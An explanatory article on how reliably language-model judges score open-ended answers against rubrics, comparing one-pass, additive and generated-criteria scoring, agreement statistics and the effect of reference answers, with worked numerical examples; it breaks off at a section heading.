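# How reliably language models score answers against rubrics: one-pass scoring, separate criteria, generated criteria and small judges

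## What a rubric judge does and how its reliability is measured

In rubric-based scoring, a large language model is given an open-ended answer and a set of written criteria, and returns a score. Developers use this method to compare models on tasks where no program can check the output, and education researchers have tried it on student work. Its appeal is that it costs less than having people read every answer. How far the scores can be trusted depends mostly on how closely they match the scores competent people would give.

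A judge is a language model prompted or trained to score answers. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a function. The function takes the type of evaluation, the criteria, the item and, optionally, a reference. It returns a result, an explanation and feedback for improving the answer. The statistics below concern only the result.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) follows education research in defining a rubric as a coherent set of criteria plus descriptions of the levels of performance. Machine-learning usage is often looser, and the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) defines a rubric as an explicit set of criteria. A criterion is one requirement, such as "names the drug's correct starting dose", and a criterion verdict is the judge's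 yes or no on whether the answer meets it.

### One answer scored three ways

Ramirez-Garcia, de-Fitero-Dominguez and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of instruction-based LLMs' capabilities to score and judge text-input problems*, collected 110 answers to ten computer-science questions from 11 students at the Universidad de Alcalá in Spain. One question was "What is the primary characteristic of an algorithm that exhibits quadratic complexity?" The reference answer, a correct answer for the judge to compare against, mentions nested loops, which in the worst case lead to n² operations on an input of size n. One student wrote, in effect, that the complexity scales quadratically with the input and that a bigger input means more complexity. The human grader gave this 1 out of 4, because the first part repeats "quadratic" from the question and the second is also true of many algorithms that aren't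 quadratic.

A general 0–4 rubric like theirs might give 0 for a wrong or off-topic answer, 1 for part of the key idea, 2 for the key idea, 3 for the key idea with some explanation, and 4 for a full explanation with examples.

In one-pass scoring, also called holistic scoring, the judge reads the whole rubric, the answer and perhaps the reference answer, and returns a single number. Here it would look for loops or n² operations, find neither, and return 1.

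Additive scoring replaces the levels with separate criteria and sums the points. Ramirez-Garcia and colleagues gave 2 of the 4 points for correctness, 1 for clarity and 1 for a proper explanation. A judge that awarded the student's answer only the clarity point would also give it 1. But nothing the student wrote is exactly false, and a judge that also accepted the answer as correct would give it 3.

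With generated criteria, also called adaptive criteria, the model first uses the reference answer and the lesson text to write score levels for the question. For example, an answer might get 4 for nested loops, n² operations and the meaning of n, 2 for quadratic growth alone, and 0 for neither. The model then scores the answer against those levels as in one-pass scoring. "Scales quadratically" could well earn a 2 under these levels, so the score depends on which levels the model wrote.

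Additive rubrics can be more elaborate than three criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source framework for rubric scoring, attach a weight w to each criterion and set v to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not:

score = Σ(w × v) / (sum of the positive weights)

Negative weights subtract points for specified errors, and the framework keeps the final score between 0 and 1. The student's answer above, with verdicts of no, yes and no, scores (0 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.25. Autorubric also has the judge assess each criterion in a separate call. This is meant to limit the halo effect, in which an overall impression of an answer influences the verdicts on individual criteria.

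All three methods are pointwise, meaning the judge scores each answer on its own. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two answers. Scores imply a ranking, but Li and colleagues warn that this ranking can contradict the judge's pairwise choices. A judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then prefer B when comparing them directly. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Agreement figures from pairwise studies are therefore of rather little use to a teacher who needs a mark out of 4.

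### Three measurements that share the name "reliability"

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) define test–retest reliability as a judge's agreement with itself across independent runs on the same items. Their related measure, self-consistency, compares each run's verdict on an item with the majority verdict over all runs. High values are easy to get, since a judge that gave every answer a 3 would score perfectly on both. In their pairwise tests, the small model Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, but its choices were 19 percentage points away from an unbiased judge's even split between first and second position.

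When several models score the same answers, their disagreements can reveal items that the rubric doesn't settle. Their agreement is weaker evidence that the scores are correct, because models can share a mistake, and judges often agree with one another more than with people.

Agreement between judges and people is the only one of these measurements that bears directly on validity, meaning whether a score captures the quality it is supposed to capture. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch repeat the standard position from psychometrics that reliability is necessary for validity but not sufficient. A judge can't be tracking quality well if its scores vary widely from run to run, but even consistent scores may be tracking length or politeness instead.

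### Measures of agreement

Suppose a human and a judge both score N answers. Percent agreement, written pₒ, is the share of answers to which they give the same score. It is easy to interpret but can be misleadingly high. If the human passes nearly every answer, a judge that passes everything will agree with the human on nearly all of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. For each category, multiply the share of answers that the human puts there by the share that the judge puts there, and add up the products. The sum, pₑ, is the agreement that two graders with those habits would reach by chance. Then

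κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would give, and negative values are worse than chance.

Plain kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as no better than a 0 against a 4. That suits yes-or-no verdicts and unordered categories, but on a graded scale it throws away most of the information. Quadratic-weighted kappa counts each disagreement by its squared size. With j for the judge's score and h for the human's,

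weighted κ = 1 − (mean of (j − h)² over the actual pairs) / (mean of (j − h)² over all possible pairings)

where "all possible pairings" matches every judge score with every human score, whichever answer it belongs to.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as kappa, α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha estimates chance disagreement from all graders' scores pooled together, whereas kappa uses each grader's own distribution of scores. Alpha also handles more than two graders, missing scores, and different definitions of distance between scores.

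Kendall's tau ignores the numbers and looks only at order. Take every pair of answers. The pair is concordant if judge and human rank the two the same way, and discordant if they rank them opposite ways. With C concordant and D discordant pairs out of P in total, of which the human ties Tₕ and the judge ties Tⱼ,

τ = (C − D) / √((P − Tₕ)(P − Tⱼ))

Huynh and colleagues chose Kendall's tau, in the version known as tau-b, because judges often compress or shift the scale relative to people, which lowers kappa even when the ordering is good. Pearson correlation, r, measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Like tau, it doesn't change when a judge scores every answer too low by the same amount. Such a shift doesn't matter for ranking models, but a student who needs a 2 to pass could fail if the judge scores every answer one point low.

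### Measures of error, and the split into bias and scatter

Error measures stay in the units of the scale. Let d be the judge's score minus the human's on one answer. Then

MAD = mean of |d|

RMSE = √(mean of d²)

MAD is the mean absolute deviation, which many papers call the mean absolute error, MAE. (The Alcalá abstract expands MAD as "median", but the study's results section has "mean".) RMSE, the root mean square error, gives large misses extra weight. Dividing the MAE by the length of the scale, the top score minus the bottom one, lets us compare studies with different scales. An average miss of one point becomes 0.25 on a 0–4 scale and 0.10 on a 0–10 scale.

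Two judges with the same RMSE can have quite different problems. Call the average difference b, and write each d as b plus a remainder. If you square and average, the cross term drops out, because the remainders sum to zero:

RMSE² = b² + variance of d

The term b is the judge's average bias, which is negative if the judge is severe and positive if it is lenient. The variance is scatter, the part of the error that changes from answer to answer. Anyone with a sample of human scores can estimate b and subtract it from the judge's scores, which corrects the bias if b is the same on new answers but does not remove the scatter.

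One judge in the Alcalá study shows why the subtraction is worth doing. Its scores averaged 1.818 against the human's 2.636, with an RMSE of 1.214. So b is −0.82, b² is 0.67, and about 0.80 of the total squared error of 1.47 remains as variance, a typical scatter of 0.90 points. Error measures don't include a baseline, but a useful one is a program that ignores the answers and gives every student the human average. Its RMSE would equal the standard deviation of the human scores, about 1.17, which is lower than this judge's. With the severity removed, the judge's error is 0.90, comfortably below 1.17, so its scores do carry information about the answers, which the raw RMSE doesn't show.

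### Two judges worked through

If humans pass 90 of 100 criteria and a judge passes all 100, they agree on 90% of the criteria. Chance agreement is 1.0 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.

Now imagine a judge that is always exactly one point too strict. Let the humans give 25 answers each of the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, so that the judge gives 25 each of 0, 1, 2 and 3. (A human 0 would spoil the pattern, because the judge could go no lower.)

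| Measure | Passes everything | One point too strict |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, plain | 0 | −0.23 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic-weighted | 0 | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.67 |
| Pearson's r and Kendall's tau | undefined | 1 |
| MAD | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| MAE divided by scale length | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| RMSE | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Average bias | +0.10 | −1.00 |
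| Scatter (standard deviation of d) | 0.30 | 0 |

The strict judge never gives the right score, but it orders the answers perfectly, and adding one point to each of its scores would correct them. Depending on the statistic, a paper could accurately report its agreement as anything from −0.23 to 1. The judge that passes everything has smaller errors but is useless, and its correlations are undefined because its scores never vary. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics side by side for this reason. Correlation shows whether the judge orders answers correctly, mean absolute error shows when it is consistently too strict, and kappa measures agreement on pass or fail, the key decision in German grading.

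Kappa can be misleadingly low when one label dominates, because pₑ is then close to 1 and a few disagreements can lower the value sharply. In an extreme case from *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three expert raters agreed 99.0% of the time on one label, but their average kappa was 0.17 because 99.3% of the labels were positive. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports PABAK and Gwet's AC1 alongside raw agreement. For yes-or-no labels, PABAK is 2pₒ − 1, and AC1 uses kappa's formula but sets pₑ to 2q(1 − q), where q is the average pass rate of the two graders.

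Substitutes such as PABAK and AC1 are reasonable for showing that human raters agree on a lopsided label, but they are poor protection against a judge that passes everything, which gets a PABAK of 0.80 and an AC1 of 0.89. No single coefficient is safe to rely on for lopsided criteria, so the raw counts need to be reported too.

### What to report

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) give the fullest advice on reporting in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*. They looked at 24 papers on judges and found that authors rarely explain how they treated ties, invalid outputs and refusals to score. Their first rule is to name the scale before the measure. On a 1–5 scale, they prefer weighted kappa or another coefficient that respects order. On yes-or-no verdicts, they show that Pearson's r, Spearman's rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient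 are all the same number, so reporting more than one adds no evidence. Kappa does add information, because it equals phi when judge and human pass the same share of criteria and falls below phi in absolute value as their pass rates differ more.

Readers also need the confusion matrix, a two-by-two table that counts each combination of yes and no verdicts from the judge and the human. Accuracy, kappa and phi all stay the same if the number of wrongly passed criteria is swapped with the number of wrongly failed ones. A strict judge and a lenient judge can therefore score the same on all three measures, but the table shows which is which.

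A report should also say how a reliability figure was aggregated. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a rubric with two criteria, an easy, common one with a kappa of 0.9 and a hard, rare one with a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa near 0.85, while averaging the two criteria gives 0.55. Both figures are correct, but only the average would lead a reader to suspect that the judge is failing on half the rubric. When resampling is used to compute error bars, it should draw whole answers rather than single verdicts, because one misreading can cause several wrong verdicts on the same answer.

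Some judges may reply that they cannot assess a criterion. In one made-up set of 100 judgments, kappa was 0.42 when those cases were dropped, 0.39 when they were counted as "no" and 0.37 when they were kept as a third category. Dropping them is defensible if the author reports how many there were, since a kappa of 0.7 shows less about a judge's reliability when the judge scored only 60% of the cases than when it scored 95%.

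Norman and colleagues report that judges on MT-Bench, a set of pairwise comparisons labelled "A", "B" or "tie", scored 34 to 41 percentage points lower on kappa than on exact match. The gap is more likely to come from leaving every comparison that people had called a tie out of the exact-match figure than from chance agreement of about one third, which is the paper's explanation. At that level of chance, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78, but they found values around 0.49. Their advice to report a chance-corrected figure is still sound, but the size of the gap doesn't show how much of the raw agreement was due to luck.

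### Human graders as the yardstick

A kappa of 0.6 between a judge and a human is hard to interpret unless we know what kappa two humans would reach. Verbal labels such as "moderate" (0.41 to 0.60) and "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80), which *Judge's Verdict* (2025) lists, don't help much because they are conventions. The same paper has a better test, which counts a judge as human-like if its average kappa lies within one standard deviation of the human graders' average kappa with each other, which was 0.801. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror propose a formal statistical procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human annotators, using a modest set of human-scored examples. *BenGER* uses this procedure as its primary criterion.

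Noise in human grades also puts a ceiling on how well any judge can correlate with them. If a single grader has reliability R (the correlation between two such graders), the average of k graders has reliability kR / (1 + (k − 1)R), and no judge can be expected to correlate with that average above the square root of the average's reliability. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) calculates this ceiling for SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries with human ratings. For coherence, one expert's reliability was 0.56 and that of the average of three experts was 0.79, which gives a ceiling of 0.89. Huynh and colleagues found that in essay scoring and instruction-following, judges agreed more with humans where humans agreed more with each other.

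Narayanan's main result is that a judge's agreement with human graders can depend heavily on which panel it is compared with. In SummEval, three experts and five crowdworkers rated the same summaries under the same instructions. One judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, correlated 0.55 with the experts on average and 0.04 with the crowdworkers. Each crowdworker correlated about 0.62 with the rest of the crowd panel, so they weren't guessing. The experts' average predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. Both panels would have passed a check of the graders' reliability, but they were evidently rating different things. Expert scores varied with which system had written the summary, while the crowd's scores varied with the source article and hardly at all with the system.

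This is one dataset, and Narayanan doesn't claim to know which panel was right. The panels also followed different procedures. The experts saw each other's first-round scores before scoring again, and agreement among them rose from an alpha of 0.41 to 0.71, so their final scores partly reflect their influence on each other. Anyone reporting "agreement with humans" should at least describe who the humans were, how many scored each answer, and whether they worked independently.

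Many studies have no measure of agreement between human graders. In the Alcalá study, one evaluator scored all 110 answers, so we can't tell whether a second teacher's scores would have been closer to the first's than the judge's were.

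## Scoring a whole answer in one pass, with and without a reference answer

Some parts of a one-pass scoring prompt matter far more than others, and the reference answer matters most.

### The prompt, part by part

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a fairly typical template. It opens with a task description instructing the judge to write feedback based strictly on the rubric, then an integer score from 1 to 5. It then gives the question, the answer, an optional reference answer that would score 5, and a rubric with one criterion and a description of each score level.

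The judge needs the question to identify which parts of the answer the question had already given the student. In the Alcalá example, a judge given only the answer couldn't detect that "quadratic" came from the question.

The level descriptions turn an opinion about quality into a number, but they can leave open how much a particular flaw should lower the score. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam answer that reached an acceptable result without citing the decisive provision. Three human examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8. Three LLM judges gave it 5.5, 5.5 and 6, because they all matched it to a level described as a correct final answer with acceptable reasoning. That description doesn't specify how many marks to deduct for the missing provision, and one examiner thought the omission should lose nearly all of them.

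Finer scales also give a judge more ways to be wrong. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), which covers judgments of whether search results are relevant, reports lower kappa on a graded scale than on a yes-or-no one, and far more overrating than underrating on both. Some of the drop may come from using unweighted kappa on a graded scale. However, converting the graded scores to yes or no afterwards produced less overrating than asking the judges for a yes or no directly. Someone who needs only pass or fail may therefore do better to collect graded scores and apply the cut-off later.

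The feedback comes before the score so that the reasoning can influence the score. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. However, Bavaresco and colleagues (2025), who compiled more than 70,000 items with human judgments, found that step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably improve agreement with those judgments. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, judges with a reference answer did better when they gave a verdict directly than when they reasoned first. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes two cases in which the judge correctly identified the student's key error in a mathematics solution but still scored the solution too high.

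### Reading out the score

The obvious way to get a score is to take the number the judge writes. G-Eval, a method that Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the model's probabilities instead. Before writing the score, the model assigns each possible token a raw value, z. Restricting these to the tokens "1" to "5" and rescaling them so that they sum to 1 gives

P(s) = exp(zₛ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₅))

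score = Σ s × P(s)

Suppose a judge produces these probabilities for two answers:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely score | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3 | 3.35 |
| Answer B | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.70 |

For answer A, the average is 0.05 + 0.20 + 1.20 + 1.40 + 0.50 = 3.35. Both answers get a 3 if the judge writes its most likely score, but A's average is clearly higher.

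The probability-weighted average can reach 1 or 5 only if the judge is completely certain, so scores bunch towards the middle. Not every commercial model makes its probabilities available. If the judge writes feedback first, the probabilities depend on that feedback and don't show how much the score would vary with different feedback. The spread of the probabilities also isn't a good guide to the likely error, since *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* found that judges' confidence had little to do with whether they were correct.

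The model may also encode information about quality that its score doesn't reflect. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (November 2026) had two 27-billion-parameter models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, score the SummEval summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. They recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes, just before it gave a score. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses activations as a small number of active features, to pick out a few dozen features that tracked the experts' ratings. Finally, they fitted a probe, a simple regression from those features to the median expert rating, on 1,280 summaries and tested it on the other 320.

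The probe agreed with the experts better than the judge's score did in seven of the eight combinations of model and criterion. For coherence, alpha was 0.50 for the score and 0.68 for the probe with Gemma, and 0.59 and 0.68 with Qwen. The score did better only with Gemma on consistency, where it reached 0.64 and the probe 0.56. The probe's two gains on relevance were small enough to be noise.

The comparison favours the probe in two ways. Only the probe was trained on expert ratings, and the judge's score was G-Eval's average rounded to a whole number, which would make answers A and B tie again. Haldar and colleagues addressed the training advantage by also fitting the judge's output to the expert ratings, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

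The study's most striking result is on fluency, where the scores had alphas of −0.42 and −0.11 and the probes reached 0.56 and 0.60. This probably overstates how much information about fluency the judges encoded. The rubric penalised formatting problems and SummEval's text is all lower-case, so the judges may have marked down nearly everything. When experts give mostly high ratings, uniformly harsh scoring is enough to push alpha below zero. The study is also correlational, so it doesn't show that the judges use the probed features when they produce a score.

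### Without a reference, the judge has to solve the problem

A judge without a reference answer has to recall the correct answer or work it out to decide whether a response is correct, while a judge with a reference mostly has to compare two texts. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters.

Krumdick and colleagues combined 160 business and finance questions with 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Financial professionals wrote the business and finance questions with full solutions, spending about an hour on each. GPT-4 had written the reference answers for the MT-Bench questions, and Krumdick and colleagues corrected them after finding that 15 were wrong or had invalid reasoning. Six models answered all 200 questions. Each of the 1,200 answers received three human annotations, under the rule that an answer with any error was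 marked wrong. The annotations produced a clear verdict for 86% of the answers.

Five of the same models then judged each answer correct or incorrect five times, and the majority decided each judge's verdict. People had also graded these models' own answers, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had answered correctly from those it had answered incorrectly. The table gives Cohen's kappa between the judges' verdicts and the human verdicts.

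| Judge | Got it right, no reference | Got it right, human reference | Got it wrong, no reference | Got it wrong, own answer as reference | Got it wrong, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

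Without a reference answer, the judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. Giving them a human reference fixed most of this problem, but using the judge's own wrong answer as the reference did not.

The questions a judge gets wrong are probably harder for every model, so the two groups of questions probably have different mixes of right and wrong answers. Kappa depends on that mix, which is likely why GPT-4o's kappa is 0.81 for one group and 0.59 for the other. The gain from adding a reference is cleaner evidence than a comparison between the groups, because it is measured within one group.

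A model can write the reference answer, but someone has to check it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o's verified answer and 0.69 with the human answer. The verified model answer therefore gave about two-thirds of the improvement that the human answer did. Judges also showed self-preference, passing more wrong answers when the answers were their own, and using their own answers as references made this worse.

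These judges all date from 2024, and current models can answer many more of the questions. But people also want to evaluate current models on harder questions, so the problem persists. In July 2026, Chalamalasetti and Vajjala reported much the same pattern in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first tested whether each judge knew the task, then varied whether and where a reference appeared in the prompt. Across three languages, judges without a reference gave too much credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference flipped as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, though that figure is the extreme and not the typical result. The changes generally agreed with a subset of human annotations.

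A judge should have less trouble when the fault is visible in the text itself. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that judges without references were unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at recognising overt harms such as violence. This difference makes sense because spotting bad financial advice requires knowing the rules.

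For tasks with no single correct answer, the benefit of a reference depends more on the instructions that come with it. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open-weight judges on five sets of human preferences, with references written by GPT-4o. In pairwise judging, simply inserting the reference into an existing prompt raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.0%. A prompt that explained how to use the reference, for example to check facts, reached 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for their own best prompt without a reference.

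They also ran a pointwise version, in which each answer got its own score and the higher score counted as the judge's preference. With a reference answer, the open-weight judges improved from 67.8% to 73.6%, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 improved only from 80.0% to 81.7%. The two prompts also differed in other ways, so part of these gains may come from better instructions. This version still tests which of two answers the judge prefers, not how close its scores are to a person's.

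### What a reference answer costs

A reference answer shows only one way to answer correctly. On the Alcalá question, a student could correctly write that doubling the input quadruples the number of steps without mentioning the reference's nested loops, but a judge that required the loops would take marks off.

*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of legal questions about statutes, gives an idea of the size of this effect. A judge given the official answers agreed with human raters on 88.3% of GPT-4o's answers. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the raters had accepted, and accepted only 0.9% that they had rejected. It therefore failed 15% of the correct answers and passed 3% of the incorrect ones, which lowered GPT-4o's measured accuracy from 72% to 62%. Some of the rejected answers were factually right but less specific than the reference.

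*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) points out that averaging several judges' scores can't remove an error the judges share, such as low scores for correct answers that the references omit. The prompt can also make a judge stricter than necessary. Shi and colleagues' prompt discourages content that goes beyond the reference, which is sensible for short factual replies but not for an essay exam.

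One possible remedy, proposed in *RevisEval* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), is to adapt the reference to each answer so that the two are organised similarly. But the model that adapts the reference has to recognise which parts of the answer are wrong, which brings back some of the original problem.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and does harm when it is one of many. On 500 test cases, balanced accuracy (the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and on incorrect answers) was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with relevant background knowledge and 0.919 with a reference. Part of the last figure comes from simple matching, because the correct answers in these cases repeat the reference. The evidence for harm is weaker. On 310 summaries, a reference led the judge to flag more error-free sentences, but the increase was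 statistically significant under only one of two ways of scoring the output.

A wrong reference is a more serious problem. Krumdick and colleagues edited their human references to contain a mistake that changed the final answer. On the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, the judges' overall kappa fell to 0.21, compared with 0.46 when they had no reference. A reference from an unrelated question did no such damage, giving a kappa of 0.50. Occasionally a judge identified the mistake and graded the answer correctly.

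Users don't always want a judge to overrule the reference in this way. A teacher may want answers marked by the definition in the course text, or the reference may be more recent than the judge's training data. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong names or terms and wrote candidate answers to match either the original reference or the wrong one. They instructed 13 judges to grade by the reference provided. When the replacement was a random one of the same type, GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8%.

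A judge that ignored the reference would score close to 0% here, because it would pass the answers it should fail and vice versa. An accuracy near 50% fits a judge that rejects almost everything, and Lee and colleagues did find the largest drop on answers that matched the replaced reference. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement was the answer the judge itself would have given. Reasoning examples and more detailed instructions did not fix the problem, but newer models and reasoning models did much better. On the same test, GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and Qwen 3 30B fell to 49.3% in its ordinary version but scored 85.2% in its reasoning version.

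Judges followed wrong references in one study and ignored them in the other, most likely because of differences in how much they already knew. Krumdick and colleagues made subtle changes to long solutions of hard problems, whereas Lee and colleagues contradicted well-known facts, and the more plausible of Lee's replacements caused smaller drops. If this explanation is right, a judge is least likely to catch an error in the reference on the questions where it needs the reference most.

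### Scales, wording and repeated runs

Li, Dou and colleagues also tested how much the rubric's format matters. They listed the score levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and replaced the numerals with letters or Roman numerals. On FLASK, a set of 2,001 answers with human scores, GPT-4o's rank correlation with the human scores stayed between 0.55 and 0.58 in every version. The correlation for the much smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 0.50 to as low as 0.46.

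They recommend trying unconventional formats, such as descending levels or letter grades, because these sometimes improved the correlation. The evidence for this is weak, since correlation with human scores never rose by much more than 0.03, and a format that helped one judge could hurt another. For example, Roman numerals mostly helped GPT-4o and mostly hurt the Qwen models. It seems safer to keep the levels in a sensible order and test any change on answers that people have scored.

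The score attached to the reference had a much larger effect. When the reference was scored 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges tended to give the new answer a similar score, and Qwen3-8B's correlation changed by nearly 0.2. A reference scored 5 worked best. With it, DeepSeek-V3 also gave fewer 5s than it did without a reference, when more than half of all answers got a 5. For the Qwen judges, a reference scored 3 or lower was no better than none, so a mediocre sample answer is a poor choice as the only reference in the prompt.

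Prompt wording also matters, more for some judges than others. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, compared three prompts by macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each verdict category equal weight. Averaged over judges and criteria, the best and worst prompts differed by at most 1.5 points in English and by 4.2 in Urdu. The gap was less than a point for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, but 5.7 points for Llama 3.1 70B. Without averaging, the gap for one judge in one language on a given criterion was typically 5.5 to 9.6 points.

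If there is only time to improve either the rubric's content or the judge's instructions, the rubric is probably the better choice. In *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), which tests audio models for hallucinations, kappa varied slightly more across three versions of the question-specific reference rubric (0.72 to 0.80) than across three versions of the judge's instructions (0.74 to 0.80).

Even with an identical prompt, the score can change from run to run. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges on answers to 5,000 prompts, with ten runs each, and found that their ratings were inconsistent and clustered near the top of the scale. In the earlier example, if the judge draws its score for answer A at random from the probabilities given, two runs agree only about 30% of the time, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.96. Setting the temperature, which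 controls the randomness, to zero hides the variation, because the judge then returns 3 every time even though a 4 was nearly as likely.

Averaging works better. The mean of five runs has a standard deviation of only 0.43, and with more runs it approaches 3.35, G-Eval's weighted average. So for a judge that scores without reasoning first, reading the probabilities once gives the same result as averaging a very large number of runs. Neither method removes a judge's general harshness or a misreading that recurs in every run. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

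*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public-law exams, takes the median of three judges from different developers, so one unusually strict or lenient judge has little influence. It also includes a simple check of the scale, in which the judges score three answers to each case: the reference solution itself, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A working judge should score the first near the top and the other two near the bottom. The first is easy to score correctly, however, because the answer is identical to the reference the judge is given. A correct solution that reaches the result by different reasoning would be a harder test.

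## Scoring separate yes-or-no criteria and adding the points

The level descriptions in a one-pass rubric often don't specify how many points to deduct for a particular fault, which is why one Thai bar-exam answer received marks from 1 to 8. An additive rubric specifies this in advance by giving each merit or fault its own criterion and weight. The judge only decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the score is the weighted sum of those verdicts divided by the points available.

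### What the sum assumes

Adding points makes sense only if the criteria cover what matters, do not overlap, are judged independently, and can compensate for one another, so that meeting one makes up for missing another. Real rubrics often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

A merit that no criterion covers earns no points, even if a human grader would value it highly. Overlapping criteria count the same merit more than once. If one criterion requires the drug's name and another requires the name and the dose, an answer that omits the name loses both points. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) derives a bound on how often a weighted set of criteria leads to a wrong verdict. Adding criteria keeps lowering the error as long as each new one tends to agree with human preference and isn't correlated with the rest. If criteria are correlated,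 their weights need to account for the correlation.

*GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive abilities, sensibly requires each rubric criterion to be unambiguous, test exactly one thing, allow a clear verdict, and be independent of the others. A rubric can follow all of these rules and still omit something important, or allow points for several minor merits to offset a fatal error.

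Exam marks are sometimes close to a weighted sum of yes-or-no verdicts. Rao and Callison-Burch had the graders' verdicts and final marks for 1,240 student answers to four college chemistry questions, but not the weights. They estimated the weights by regression, and for three of the four questions the weighted sum accounted for at least 98.5% of the variation in the marks.

On a criterion with a negative weight, the verdict "met" means the answer has the fault, so a judge that tends to answer yes is lenient on the positive criteria and harsh on the negative ones. Because the Autorubric framework doesn't let the total fall below 0, an answer with one serious error and an answer with five can get the same score. If all the weights are negative, the score starts at 1 and each fault lowers it in proportion to its weight.

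Points from other criteria shouldn't make up for failing some requirements. For example, a medical answer that recommends a lethal dose shouldn't get 9 points out of 10 for its other qualities. One solution is to make such a criterion a must-have and multiply the total by its verdict (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail), so that failing it sets the score to zero. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of instruction following over several turns of conversation, treats every criterion this way, so an answer passes only if it meets all of them.

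A judge's errors matter much more when criteria are must-haves. Suppose a judge passes 90% of the criteria that answers truly meet, with independent errors. On a task with ten criteria, a perfect answer would score 9 out of 10 on average if the points are added, but would have only a 35% chance of passing (0.9¹⁰) if all ten are must-haves. It therefore seems wise to use few must-haves and have a person review the answers that fail one.

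Partial credit replaces the yes or no with a few graded values, such as 0, ½ and 1. Rao and Callison-Burch tested both kinds of criterion on CHARM-100, a set of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with model-written reference labels. Gemini 3 Flash matched the label 87% of the time on the single yes-or-no criterion, factual accuracy, and 38–58% of the time on four graded criteria. But 85–93% of its graded scores were within one step of the label, and a one-step error changes the score by only part of the criterion's points. Because only one criterion was yes-or-no, the comparison can't establish which format is more reliable in general.

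### How errors in single verdicts affect the total

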